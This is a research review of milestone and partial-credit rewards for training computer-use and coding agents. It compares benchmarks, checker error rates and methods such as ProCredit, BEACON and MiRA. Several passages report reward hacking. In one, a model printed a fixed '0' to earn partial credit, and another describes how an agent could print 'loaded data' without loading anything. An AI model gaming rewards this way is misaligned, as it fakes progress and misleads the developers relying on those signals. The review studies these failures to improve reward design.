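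People can also do the checking themselves. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark of software repair, three professionals reviewed a model's verdicts on 946 attempts at an average of one per hour. The table compares these figures by applying *ORCA*'s pay rate to all of them.

| Work | Hours per item | Cost at $24 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany: build the environment, one task and its checkpoints | 17 | $410 |
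| *OSWorld 2.0*: two people complete one task during validation | 3.2 | $77 |
| *ORCA*: write and verify one project-level task | 2.5 | $60 |
| First OSWorld: check one task before release | 1.1 | $26 |
| *SWE-Cycle*: review one verdict | 1 | $24 |

At 17 hours per task, a training set of 10,000 tasks would take about 170,000 hours and cost around $4 million. A developer who already has the tasks and a working environment would pay much less, because they would only need to write and validate the checkpoints. Either way, every new task adds labor costs, which limits task coverage.

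Human checking is much less practical for training, because the reviewing time grows with every attempt. If an agent makes eight attempts at each of 500 tasks, reviewing them at the pace of *SWE-Cycle*'s annotators would take 4,000 hours, and training may go through the tasks many times. More careful review takes longer. *OSReward* (2026), a test of models that judge computer-use agents, had three annotators label each attempt independently and senior researchers settle disagreements, which took roughly 800 hours in all. People therefore have to write checkpoints for training in a form that a program or model can check.

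Checkpoints also need upkeep. Pan and colleagues found that over three months, 7 of their 542 tasks expired and the recorded route changed for another 11. Each repair took about half as much human effort as the original annotation. At that rate, a year's maintenance would take around 7 percent of the original effort.

The first OSWorld needed far more repair. After its release, other laboratories and users reported about 300 problems, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. Even at half time, that would be around 1,600 hours, four times as long as the checks before release took. XLANG Lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

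### How often the checks are wrong

Many of the problems with OSWorld's checks came from valid solutions that the annotators had not considered. One task asked for a change to the background in the VS Code editor. The annotators had marked it as impossible because the built-in settings did not allow it, but an agent could do it with an extension. Another task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. There were two reasonable ways to treat the empty line between them, but the scoring program accepted only one. The team often fixed such checks by adding accepted answers and giving full marks for any of them.

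After these repairs, the research organization Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and still found serious errors in about 10 percent of tasks. One reviewer went through every task and another examined a random sample. Some checks were too strict. One task asked for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but its check also required pickup and return at noon. Others were too lax. Another task asked the agent to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet at 260 percent, and its check accepted any lower figure, even an unreadable 10 percent.

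A precise error rate for *OSWorld 2.0* is harder to establish. In an analysis of four models' runs, GPT-5.5 labeled 31 to 43 percent of runs, depending on the model, as having a possible mismatch between what the agent did and what the environment or scoring program recorded. People verified the labels. The label also covers expired logins and unpredictable behavior in the environment, so it is much broader than faulty checks. Some checks were faulty, however. In a visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate showed $12,000 when the program cost $18,000, asked the user for a new one and submitted the application. It lost the remaining points because of how the scoring program standardized answers.

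Errors matter more when a task has many checkpoints and the agent must pass them all. Suppose each of 27 checks wrongly rejects good work 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. A flawless attempt would lose only 1 percent of its partial credit on average, but it would have a 24 percent chance of failing at least one check. Occasional false rejections therefore affect a reward for the share of checkpoints passed much less than a bonus for passing all of them.

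The model that judges the checkpoints that are harder to check with code seems to add little error. The team tested four judge configurations on results from 20 tasks. These matched human labels on 93.0 to 98.5 percent of decisions, and the team chose the most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the team weighted decisions by their share of the score, this judge differed from the human labels 1.4 percent of the time. Since it decides only 11.53 percent of the total score, its errors would affect about 0.16 percent of that total.

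Human reviewers can also be consistent. A second researcher rechecked 48 of the *SWE-Cycle* reviews without seeing the first reviewer's answers and found one discrepancy, though with so small a sample the true discrepancy rate could be as high as about 11 percent.

These agreement rates measure whether people and models apply a given check in the same way. For trajectory coverage, it matters more whether two annotators would choose the same checkpoints for a task, which these rates don't measure. For example, two reviewers can agree that an agent never applied the genre filter on Rotten Tomatoes and both overlook that the agent didn't need the filter to complete the task.

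### Checks in a benchmark and checks in training

The website addresses, form entries and database records that benchmark checks rely on can also supply rewards. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such evidence makes computer use a natural setting for reinforcement learning, but they caution that these rewards may be incomplete or open to gaming. The *OSWorld 2.0* team designed its checkpoints for measurement and audited them by hand, and contrasts them with checks that developers generate as training rewards.

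A fault that barely matters in a benchmark can matter a great deal in training. An agent that has never trained on the spreadsheet task will probably zoom out to a sensible level, so the lax check gives the right score. During training, an agent that happens to zoom out to 10 percent gets the same reward as one that stops at 100, so the reward does not discourage the useless result. The strict check on rental cars would teach an agent to set both times to noon even when the user had not asked for it. Construction records can reveal such faults, but not how often an agent in training would learn to exploit a lax check or obey an overly strict one.

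Pan and colleagues came closer to this question by using the key nodes to guide agents while they worked. A second model compared the agent's progress with the human-written list and gave it feedback. On 130 tasks, the share of key nodes that a GPT-4 agent reached rose from 46.9 to 52.3 percent, and the researchers conclude that human-written key nodes help. But the share of tasks in which it reached all of them fell from 16.9 to 12.3 percent, or from 22 tasks to 16. One possible reason is that the second model also decided when the task was finished and may have stopped some attempts too early. The agent was not trained during the experiment, so the results don't show whether an agent trained on key nodes would learn to reach more of them without finishing more tasks.

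## Training experiments with milestones written by people

The easiest way to get human-written milestones is to reuse the checks that already decide whether an agent has succeeded. AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday phone and web apps, comes with small programs that inspect the apps' data when the agent stops. Suppose a user asks the agent to move a wake-up alarm to 6:00 and turn off two other alarms, "Gym" and "Work". Three checks cover the request, one for each alarm. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) run the checks after each of the agent's turns during training instead of only at the end, which gives them milestones without new annotation.

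### Rerunning the acceptance checks

Progress, *Φ*ₜ, is the share of checks that pass after turn *t*. The reward for the turn is the change in progress, *r*ₜ = *c*(*Φ*ₜ − *Φ*ₜ₋₁), with *c* set to 0.5. In the alarm task, each newly passed check earns about 0.17. Success adds 1, so a successful attempt earns 1.5 and a failed one at most 0.5. The checks describe the final state, so every successful route earns the full amount and the method does not need a shortcutting rule like that of Fu and colleagues.

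The algorithm uses these rewards in two ways. Like GRPO, it compares whole attempts at the same task, but it does so by their total score. It also credits each turn with the reward earned from that turn onward, minus the average of this quantity over all turns in the group. The final advantage is the sum of the two. Within an attempt, a turn's advantage therefore exceeds the next turn's by the reward for the progress made in that turn.

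Ma and colleagues work through a group of three attempts at the alarm task. The first reads the list of alarms and declares the job done. The second changes the wake-up time and turns off Gym, but forgets Work. The third completes the task. GRPO would penalize the first two equally. Under ProCredit, both turns of the first attempt get an advantage of −1.44. In the second attempt, changing the wake-up time gets −0.69 and stopping too early gets −1.02. Training therefore discourages even the useful step, though less than the mistake, because another attempt in the group did better. If the third attempt had failed as badly as the first, changing the wake-up time would have had a positive advantage.

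The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 AppWorld tasks, with three training runs for each method. The table shows the average percentage of 168 new tasks that the agents completed.

| Training reward | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only, GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Success only, best of four algorithms | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| GRPO with final progress added to the score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
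| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit with discounting | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

The gain is clearest for the smallest model. On a harder set of 417 tasks, some with apps that the agents had not seen in training, the 4B model completed 53.0 percent with ProCredit and 49.1 percent with the best success-only method. For the two larger models, ProCredit led the best other method in the table by 1.2 and 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models fail less often, so progress rewards add less information. In a second environment, ToolSandbox, ProCredit beat GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points, but the test had only 21 tasks, so one task changes the score by 4.8 points.

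Two ablations (experiments that change one part of a method) help explain the gain. In the third row of the table, each attempt gets the same total score as under ProCredit, but all its turns share the credit. This did not consistently improve on GRPO. The agent benefits from learning which turn made the progress, and knowing how far each attempt got adds little by itself.

The second ablation discounts later rewards by 5 percent for each turn of delay, which makes longer attempts less valuable even when they succeed. When every attempt in a group succeeded, the discounted version gave the shortest one the most credit per turn more than 90 percent of the time. The 9B agent's attempts became 20 percent shorter than GRPO's, and its success rate on the hardest tasks, which needed the extra turns, fell to 9.8 percent, compared with 19.4 percent without discounting.

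Rerunning the checks also provides a training signal from some groups that give GRPO none. Among groups where all attempts failed, 54.9 percent for the 4B agent and 38.6 percent for the 9B agent contained differences in progress. The remaining groups still gave no signal. The added computation seems acceptable, since after six hours of training on four processors, the 4B agent completed 70.4 percent of a separate set of development tasks with ProCredit and 62.0 percent with GRPO.

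### Checks that pass late or come undone

ProCredit depends on checks passing at different times. If they all pass on the last turn, every turn in the attempt gets the same credit, and the method does little more than compare total scores, as GRPO does. The same happens if a task has only one or two checks. In the long reimbursement run from *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent did not start filling in the claim until step 290. If no check passed before then, the agent would get the same credit for finding the employee number as for any pointless clicks along the way.

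The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in some AppWorld turns. Reading the alarm list passes no check, so it earns no reward of its own. It still gets as much credit as the turn after it, which is useful if the agent needed the list. But if the agent read the list five times before changing anything, all five readings would get the same credit.

Checks that pass and later fail cause less trouble. If the agent turns off Gym and later turns it back on, it earns 0.17 and then loses 0.17, so it can't collect more reward by repeating the cycle. Likewise, an agent that deleted a project it had created on GitLab would lose the reward for creating it. The turn that reversed the progress also gets less credit than the turn after it.

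This protection has one gap. Ma and colleagues count only checks that fail at the start of the task, so that progress begins at zero. A requirement to leave the user's contacts unchanged would already be met at the start, so it would not count. An agent that deleted a contact would lose the reward for success, but its progress score would not fall.

### Milestones from hand-written rules

Many environments have no acceptance checks that a program can usefully rerun. *BEACON*, a method from Wang, Yan and colleagues, instead uses hand-written rules to detect events that the environment reports, such as a successful pick-up in the ALFWorld household simulation. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the rules detect page changes that bring the agent closer to the right product. ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, reports completed subgoals, which BEACON uses directly.

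The method needs no annotation for individual tasks, but Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that designing the rules takes domain knowledge and may not work where subgoals are unclear. Once written, the rules cover every task of the same kind, so each additional task takes almost no work. The rewards built into ALFWorld and WebShop could not have replaced these rules. According to *VH-GPO* (2026), ALFWorld rewards only final success, and WebShop gives partial credit for matching some of the requested features only after the agent has bought something, which is too late to identify useful steps during the search.

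BEACON cuts each attempt into segments that end at milestones. An action in a completed segment gets a reward of *R* × *γ*ᵈ, where *R* is the milestone reward, *d* is the number of steps left before the milestone and *γ* is 0.95. Actions after the last milestone reached get no reward. The algorithm then compares each action's reward with the average for that segment among the attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds this comparison to GRPO's usual comparison of outcomes.

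Suppose two attempts both reach the milestone of picking up a mug, one in two actions and the other in six, and the milestone is worth 1. Rewards average 0.975 per action in the quick attempt and 0.883 in the slow one, and the average of those two figures, 0.929, is the baseline. Both actions in the quick attempt are above the baseline, but only the last two in the slow attempt are. The comparison therefore favors reaching the milestone quickly and, within an attempt, the actions just before it.

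Differences in method and task may explain why discounting harmed ProCredit but not BEACON. BEACON's decay restarts at each milestone and does not reduce the reward for final success, whereas ProCredit's discounted version reduced the credit from both milestones and final success. ALFWorld limited attempts to 30 steps, so saving steps would help an agent finish in time, while AppWorld allowed 50 turns and its hard tasks used many of them.

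With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BEACON completed 91.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8 percent for GRPO and 86.1 percent for GiGPO, which compares actions taken in identical states but uses no milestones. On ScienceWorld, where the environment supplied the subgoals, the success rate was 45.3 percent with BEACON and 21.1 percent with GRPO. BEACON also outperformed GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter model, by 94.5 to 77.6 percent on ALFWorld and 64.3 to 49.1 percent on ScienceWorld.

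Each ALFWorld figure comes from a single training run and 128 test attempts. The small number of attempts alone gives a margin of error of about 5 points for BEACON and 8 for GRPO. The difference between BEACON and GRPO is too large to be explained by this error, but BEACON's lead over GiGPO could be due to chance.

Wang, Yan and colleagues emphasize a much larger improvement on long tasks, from 53.5 to 92.9 percent. For every method, the result on long tasks is identical to the result on one task type, in which the agent must find and move two objects. If the six task types were about equally common in the test, the comparison rests on about 21 attempts per method. The improvement is good evidence that milestones help with fetching two objects, but weaker evidence that their benefit generally grows with task length.

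### How good the list has to be

Several of the BEACON ablations damage the milestone list or change how much it counts. All of them use the 1.5B model.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| BEACON | 91.4 | 75.6 |
| Half of the milestones dropped | 82.8 | 68.3 |
| Random cut points instead of milestones | 74.2 | 57.6 |
| Reward only for the action that reaches the milestone | 81.2 | 62.1 |
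| Equal reward for every action before the milestone | 71.8 | 64.1 |
| Milestone comparison without outcome comparison | 23.4 | 67.9 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |

With half the milestones missing, the agent kept a little over half of its gain on ALFWorld and about three-fifths on WebShop. Dividing attempts at random points was barely better than GRPO, so most of the benefit comes from placing the milestones at meaningful events.

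These tests introduce errors at random, so they don't cover the most worrying faults in human lists, which are systematic. Dropping milestones at random weakens the signal for every route, whereas a person who overlooks a route leaves out all of its milestones, which pushes the agent towards the annotated route. Random cut points add noise, but they don't consistently reward a useless action the way a badly chosen checkpoint would. The results suggest that developers can tolerate a detector that misses events, but they don't suggest the same about one with a systematic bias.

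In the equal-reward version, every action in a completed segment earns the same amount. Each action's reward therefore equals the segment average, so the milestone-level comparison in the published formula comes to zero and only GRPO's outcome comparison is left. This version should then perform about as well as GRPO. It did on ALFWorld, where it scored 71.8 percent and GRPO scored 72.8, but on WebShop it scored 64.1 percent and GRPO scored 56.8. Either a gap of seven points can arise by chance between single runs, or the training code differs from the formula in some detail.

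Removing the outcome comparison had the largest effect. The ALFWorld agent's success rate fell to 23.4 percent, far below GRPO's rate without milestones. Wang, Yan and colleagues explain that an agent can learn actions that reach milestones but lead to failure later. On WebShop, the same change left the agent at 67.9 percent, still better than GRPO, because moving towards the right product page is closely related to buying the right product. So a human-written list can replace the outcome reward when reaching its milestones nearly guarantees success, but developers would have to know in advance that it does.

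### Milestone training compared with imitation

Agents trained on human milestones might simply learn to copy a human solution. Wang, Yan and colleagues tested this by training the same 1.5B model to imitate successful example attempts, which they call oracle trajectories. It completed 43 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 81 percent for the version of BEACON that rewards only the actions that reach milestones and 91.4 percent for the full method. They conclude that the BEACON agent discovered better strategies than those in the examples.

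The examples all succeed, so imitation's 43 percent measures how well a small model can reproduce them in new situations and recover from its own mistakes, not how good their strategies are. GRPO reached 72.8 percent without milestones, so about 30 of the 48 points between imitation and BEACON could come from practice alone. The milestones account for the remaining 19 or so.

The comparison shows that milestone training gives the agent more than copying does, but the researchers compared only success rates, not the routes the agent takes. ALFWorld is also poorly suited to showing differences in route. An agent that has to put a heated egg on a table must pick up the egg and heat it on any route, so following the milestones restricts it very little. It can still search the kitchen in any order, and the rules don't favor the order in the examples.

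### Partial credit in other agents

Programming has a large supply of human-written checks called unit tests, small programs that test whether code behaves correctly. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter agent on SWE-Gym, a set of software repair tasks. Without training, the agent solved 4 percent of tasks. Training that rewarded it only when all tests passed raised this to 4.2 percent, while training that rewarded it for the share of tests passed raised it to 22 percent. The all-or-nothing reward helped little because it gave the agent so few successes to learn from.

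The same change had little effect on training models to write single programs. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards with three models and two training algorithms. Partial credit changed the first-try success rate by between −2.2 and +0.3 points. It sometimes sped up early training, but the advantage disappeared.

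Their explanation is that passing more tests does not always mean being closer to a correct program. In one problem, a brute-force solution passed 84 percent of the tests before it ran out of time, but passing the rest required a completely different method. Another program used the right method but failed every test because of a small bug. The researchers examined 392 tasks in which all the agent's attempts had failed. In 57 percent of them, partial credit encouraged at least one program with a fundamentally wrong approach and discouraged at least one that needed only a small fix.

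This points to a difference between kinds of checks. In the alarm task, each check covers a separate part of the job, so an agent that passes two of three has done two-thirds of the work. Unit tests for a single program often run the same code on different inputs, and most of them can pass while the central idea is wrong. This difference does not fully explain the SWE-Gym result, which also relied on unit tests. The low starting success rate in that experiment may have made even a poor measure of progress useful.

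Agents can also settle for partial credit. In *Agnostics* (2025), a model earned 0.2 for a program that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer, and 1 for a correct program. It learned to submit programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed value such as "0", and its rate of correct solutions fell. *COBALT* (2026) first set the reward to the exact share of tests passed, but models kept producing partly correct programs. It then switched to coarse steps, with 0.2 for passing at least half of the tests and 1 for passing all of them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes mixed effects on tasks with two requirements, one easier than the other. Partial credit sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, but in other cases it helped the model learn both when all-or-nothing rewards had failed.

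Lists that reward particular actions need more care than checks on results. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained a customer service agent on Tau-Bench, where each airline task comes with a reference sequence of correct actions. Their first reward gave 1 point for an action that matched the reference, 0.3 for looking something up and 0.1 for any other change to the database. With this reward, the 30B model completed 54 percent of test tasks, down from 58 percent before training. It completed 68 percent when they rewarded only the outcome. The milestone reward explains only part of this 14-point gap, since they attribute about 70 percent of it to a lower learning rate.

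They then compared successful and failed conversations. Lookups were equally common in both, so they cut the reward for lookups to zero. Changes outside the reference occurred almost entirely in failed conversations, so they replaced the reward for those changes with a small penalty. With these corrections, the agent completed 69.5 percent of tasks, succeeding in three more conversations out of 200 than with the outcome reward alone. The penalty suits an airline with strict rules and few valid alternatives, but in an environment with many valid routes, it would directly punish an agent for leaving the annotated one.

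In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) deliberately kept their list of milestones broad. Their agent writes programs that solve machine learning problems, and it gets partial credit for importing the necessary software, loading the data, building a model, training it and running it on the test data. The list does not specify what kind of model to build. Each stage adds only 0.1 to a starting score of −10, while a valid solution generally scores between −1 and 1, so the agent gains little by stopping at partial credit. On the three tasks shown, the agent improved faster with the stage rewards than without them.

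The program has to print a message when it completes each stage. A frozen copy of the original language model inserts these messages into the agent's code. If the agent wrote them, it could learn to print "loaded data" without loading anything. A human-written list of milestones therefore doesn't protect against reward hacking if the agent controls the evidence the checker uses.

Most of these agents are small. The largest is GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion parameters. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained it on 1,000 customer support tasks at a simulated computer parts store. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, such as noticing that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card. A language model judged the agent's final response, and the reward was the share of criteria met. After training, the agent met every criterion on 36.8% of held-out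 tasks, up from 25.4%, and its scores on three outside benchmarks rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the environment and sells such training material. They did not train a second agent on the same tasks with an all-or-nothing reward, so the improvement may come more from the tasks than from the partial credit.

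## Milestones proposed in advance by a language model

A language model can write milestones for thousands of training tasks before any agent attempts them, so every task can have milestones. These milestones may not cover the paths agents take, because the model has to predict how a good attempt will go.

ELLM, an early system of this kind from 2023, used a language model to suggest goals to an agent as it explored. In *Large Language Models for Structured Task Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and Del Ser (2025) describe these goals as varied skills in no particular order. They prefer a fixed sequence of steps towards one task, partly because they estimate that calling a large model inside the training loop would slow data collection by a factor of 10 to 100. More recent systems write the list of milestones once per task.

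### How MiRA turns four milestones into a reward

The GitLab list comes from MiRA, a method that Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They revised the paper in November. Gemini-2.5-Pro writes the four milestones for each task from a prompt with worked examples, two for each type of website. The examples are shuffled so that the model does not copy a fixed pattern. People therefore write about ten example lists, and the model writes the rest.

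MiRA does not pay the agent a bonus for each milestone. Instead, the researchers use the lists to train a second model, which estimates how far an attempt has progressed:

1. Two existing agents attempt 1,237 tasks, and a model trained to judge outcomes picks out the successful attempts. The researchers keep those that are shorter than 15 steps and contain no long repetitive loops.
2. Gemini-2.5-Pro, now acting as the checker, decides after each step which milestones the agent has reached.
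3. The researchers convert the number of milestones reached into a progress label between 0 and 1 for every step.
4. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model learns to predict the label from the task, the earlier actions and the current page.

The label rises linearly between milestones. If the list has *K* milestones and the agent reaches number *j* at step *t*ⱼ and the next one at step *t*ⱼ₊₁, the label at step *t* is [*j* + (*t* − *t*ⱼ)/(*t*ⱼ₊₁ − *t*ⱼ)]/*K*. Suppose the list has four milestones, and the agent reaches the first by opening GitLab's new-project page at step 2 and the second by finishing entering the name and visibility at step 6. Steps 2 to 6 then get labels of 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.50. After the third milestone, the label keeps rising until the end of the attempt rather than stopping at the fourth, so final actions such as verifying the result also count as progress.

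During training, the agent receives 0.3 times the change in predicted progress after each action, plus 1 for success. Moving from 0.25 to 0.50 adds 0.075, and progress can add at most 0.3 over a whole attempt. The agent can also receive the progress reward in failed attempts, although the progress model is trained only on successful ones.

The label depends on how many milestones the agent has reached, not their order, so MiRA is less strict than Zheng and colleagues' pointer. But the formula assumes that the agent reaches every milestone, so it doesn't specify how to label a successful attempt in which the checker finds only three of four. If progress still rises to 1 at the end, an unusual route gets full credit, much as it would with shortcutting. If progress stops at 0.75, the progress model learns to assign that route a lower value.

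### Why successful attempts miss milestones

To test the lists, Wang, Gooding and colleagues scored each attempt by the share of milestones it reached and compared the scores with the final results. The scores had an AUROC of 0.84, where chance is 0.5. This means that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one 84 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

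They also treated "all milestones reached" as a prediction of success. Its precision was 0.79, so 79 percent of the attempts that reached every milestone succeeded. Its recall was 0.60, so 40 percent of the successful attempts lacked credit for at least one milestone. To four decimal places, the figures are 0.7917 and 0.6032, which match 38 out of 48 and 38 out of 63, so the test probably contained only 63 successful attempts, or a multiple of that. If it was 63, the true share with a missing milestone could be from about 28 to 52 percent.

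The study does not separate alternative routes from checker mistakes, and doing so would require reading the attempts. The paper does include an example of an alternative route, in a task to like all of a certain user's posts in a forum. The first two milestones are to open the forum and search it for the user's posts. In a sample of the agent's input and output, the agent instead opens the list of submissions on the user's profile and votes from there, so a strict checker would withhold both milestones.

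Some of the lists themselves are also questionable. The last milestone for the forum task covers only "visible posts", so an agent could reach it without liking posts on later pages. The list for a shopping site task about recent Xbox controllers starts with a Wikipedia search, so an agent that found the controllers in the store's own catalog would miss that milestone.

The researchers repeated the test with longer and shorter lists and with different agents.

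| Agent | Milestones | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 3 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-12B | 4 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Gemma3-12B | 5 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Gemma3-12B | 6 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

With more milestones, completing the whole list was better evidence of success, but recall, the share of successful attempts that completed the list, fell slightly, from 0.61 with three milestones to 0.60 with four and 0.56 with six. If the checker missed each milestone independently, it would have to miss 12 percent of them to produce the recall measured with four, and recall would then be 0.68 with three and 0.46 with six. The measured recall varied much less than that, so the misses probably cluster in certain attempts. The agent may sometimes take a different route, or the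 checker may fail every time on certain tasks.

Stronger agents matched the lists better, and Wang, Gooding and colleagues conclude that these agents reach the intended milestones more reliably. But Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the agents tested, also wrote and checked the lists. It may have matched them partly because it attempts tasks the way it would plan them, in which case a capable agent with different habits would score lower. The Gemma agent also had an advantage because it had learned to pursue these milestones during earlier training with MiRA.

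### What the progress reward added in training

The researchers trained agents in six phases. In each phase they selected up to 400 new tasks from a pool of 1,573 that Gemini-2.5-Pro had generated, favoring tasks similar to those the agent had failed. The main comparison is with WebRL, an earlier method that also adapts the tasks to the agent's failures but rewards only the outcome. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and on WebArena-Lite, a verified subset.

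| Agent and test | Before reinforcement learning | WebRL | MiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, WebArena-Lite (165 tasks) | 30.9 | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemma3-12B, full WebArena (812 tasks) | 18.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, WebArena-Lite | 20.6 | 38.8 | 41.2 |

The two Gemma agents started from the same model and had the same training budget, so the first row is the fairest comparison. The 7.9-point difference amounts to 13 tasks. WebRL and MiRA differ in more than the milestones, but when the researchers removed only the progress reward from MiRA, the agent leveled off at about 35 percent. This suggests the progress reward accounts for most of the gain. The Llama result is weaker because the 2.4-point lead is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and the WebRL agent came from an earlier project with its own training setup.

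The gain also varied between websites. MiRA raised the success rate from 43.3 to 56.7 percent on GitLab and from 40.0 to 54.3 percent on a store's administration pages, but both methods completed 30.8 percent of the map tasks. Wang, Gooding and colleagues attribute the larger gains to tasks with strict procedures, in which one step depends on another. A fixed list of milestones is also least likely to rule out a good alternative in such tasks.

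After training with MiRA, the rate at which the agent got stuck in loops fell from about 33 to 21 percent, but the rate at which it stopped with a wrong answer rose to about 31 percent. The researchers found this tendency in all the trained agents, so milestones are not its only cause. But milestones such as "identify the grand total" do little to prevent it, because an agent can open the right invoice and still report the wrong number.

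The benefit depended heavily on how much weight the researchers gave to progress. In a separate, shorter experiment, they varied the weight from 0 to 0.8.

| Weight on progress | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 31.5% |
| 0.3 | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 28.5% |
| 0.8 | 25.5% |

At the highest weight, the agent did worse than with no progress reward, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the milestones at the expense of the task. If each figure comes from a single run, the gain from 0 to 0.3 could be chance, but the fall from 0.3 to 0.8 is less likely to be. The researchers describe the test tasks as a held-out validation set from WebArena-Lite, but all five rates correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 165, the size of the complete benchmark. They may therefore have chosen the weight on the same tasks they used for the final comparison, which would make MiRA's result look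 slightly better than it should.

The March version of the paper, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026), claimed a guarantee that milestones help "without biasing the agent against the primary, ground-truth objective". The November version withdraws that guarantee and states that the extra reward can change what the agent learns. The results at high weights support the November version.

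MiRA also helps least when the agent most needs help, which is when it never reaches the first milestone. Wang, Gooding and colleagues note that the reward then gives no signal, so the agent has to learn from rare successes again. Before training, their agent typically reached only the first one or two milestones.

The method also depends on a capable teacher model. Gemini-2.5-Pro generated the tasks, wrote the lists and checked the attempts, so any bias or weakness it has can affect all three. It did not have to be good at completing the tasks itself. As an agent, it completed only 23.0 percent of WebArena-Lite tasks, a little over half as many as the Gemma agent trained on its milestones.

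### How good a checklist has to be

In MiRA's tests, it is hard to tell errors in the list from errors in the checker. *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating them by giving the same checker different lists. Its model, Web-Shepherd, writes a checklist for a web task and then scores each action against it. For each item, the model adds the probability of "yes" to half the probability of "in progress", then averages the results across all items. If two items are complete, one is in progress and one is not started, the score is about 0.63.

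Web-Shepherd writes its checklist from the instruction and the starting address, although some of its training examples came from recorded solutions. Kim and colleagues kept the checklist items broad so that they depend less on one website or order of actions. For example, setting filter A and setting filter B become a single item about filtering.

They tested the scores on individual steps. At each step, the scorer ranked an expert's action alongside four incorrect ones, and it was correct if the expert's action came first. Random guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on text-only versions of WebArena and Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded web tasks.

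| Scorer and checklist | Mind2Web, new tasks | Mind2Web, new websites | Mind2Web, new domains | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checklist | 28.8 | 26.4 | 33.6 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o, its own checklist | 39.4 | 32.4 | 36.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o, reference checklist | 46.5 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 53.6 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B, its own checklist | 80.3 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 94.2 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B, reference checklist | 82.4 | 80.4 | 85.9 | 95.7 |

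Averaged over the four columns, the reference checklist raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 19 points and GPT-4o's own checklist raised it by about 4, so most of GPT-4o's gain came from having a better list. Web-Shepherd lost only about 4 points when it used its own list instead of the reference. Training had made it a much better scorer, and a good scorer seems to depend less on the exact wording of the list.

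Part of the reference lists' advantage may come from the design of the test. The test counts only the expert's action as correct, though some filtering is done to remove equivalent actions from the wrong answers. A list that resembles the expert's route would therefore do better than an equally good list for another route.

Ratings of the lists would not have predicted these results. GPT-4o compared each list with the reference and rated it from 1 to 5. It gave its own lists an average of 4.16 and those of the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd 3.91, although it gained little from its own lists. Every model's lists were rated lowest on covering all the key steps. Incorrect items were less of a problem, but some lists included using a filter or opening a customer review section that the website did not have. An agent in training could never earn credit for such an item, and a checker that requires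 the items in order would also give no credit for any later item.

Kim and colleagues used Web-Shepherd to guide agents without training them. GPT-4o-mini proposed five possible actions at each step, and Web-Shepherd chose the best. This raised the share of WebArena-Lite tasks completed from 23.6 to 34.5 percent. When GPT-4o-mini scored the actions itself with a checklist, the rate was 24.2 percent. The researchers left reinforcement learning to future work, and these gains might not carry over to it. An agent that only picks from a few proposals has less opportunity to exploit a faulty checklist than one that trains on it for thousands of attempts.

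### Training on lists with known errors

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues trained agents on faulty lists of subgoals. They used small grid worlds, where an agent might have to collect a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The correct subgoals in these worlds are known, so the researchers could measure errors in the lists without using a model to check them. Three open language models wrote lists for 1,000 layouts of each of six environments.

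The best model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, placed 97 percent of subgoals correctly in a small key-and-door environment. In an environment with four connected rooms, it placed 54 percent correctly, and only 179 of its 1,000 lists were entirely right. In the hardest maze, it placed 45 percent correctly and got no complete list right. The models were good at logical sequences, such as fetching a key before opening a door, but poor at working out how rooms connect. These models are old by current standards, so the size of their errors matters less than their effect on training.

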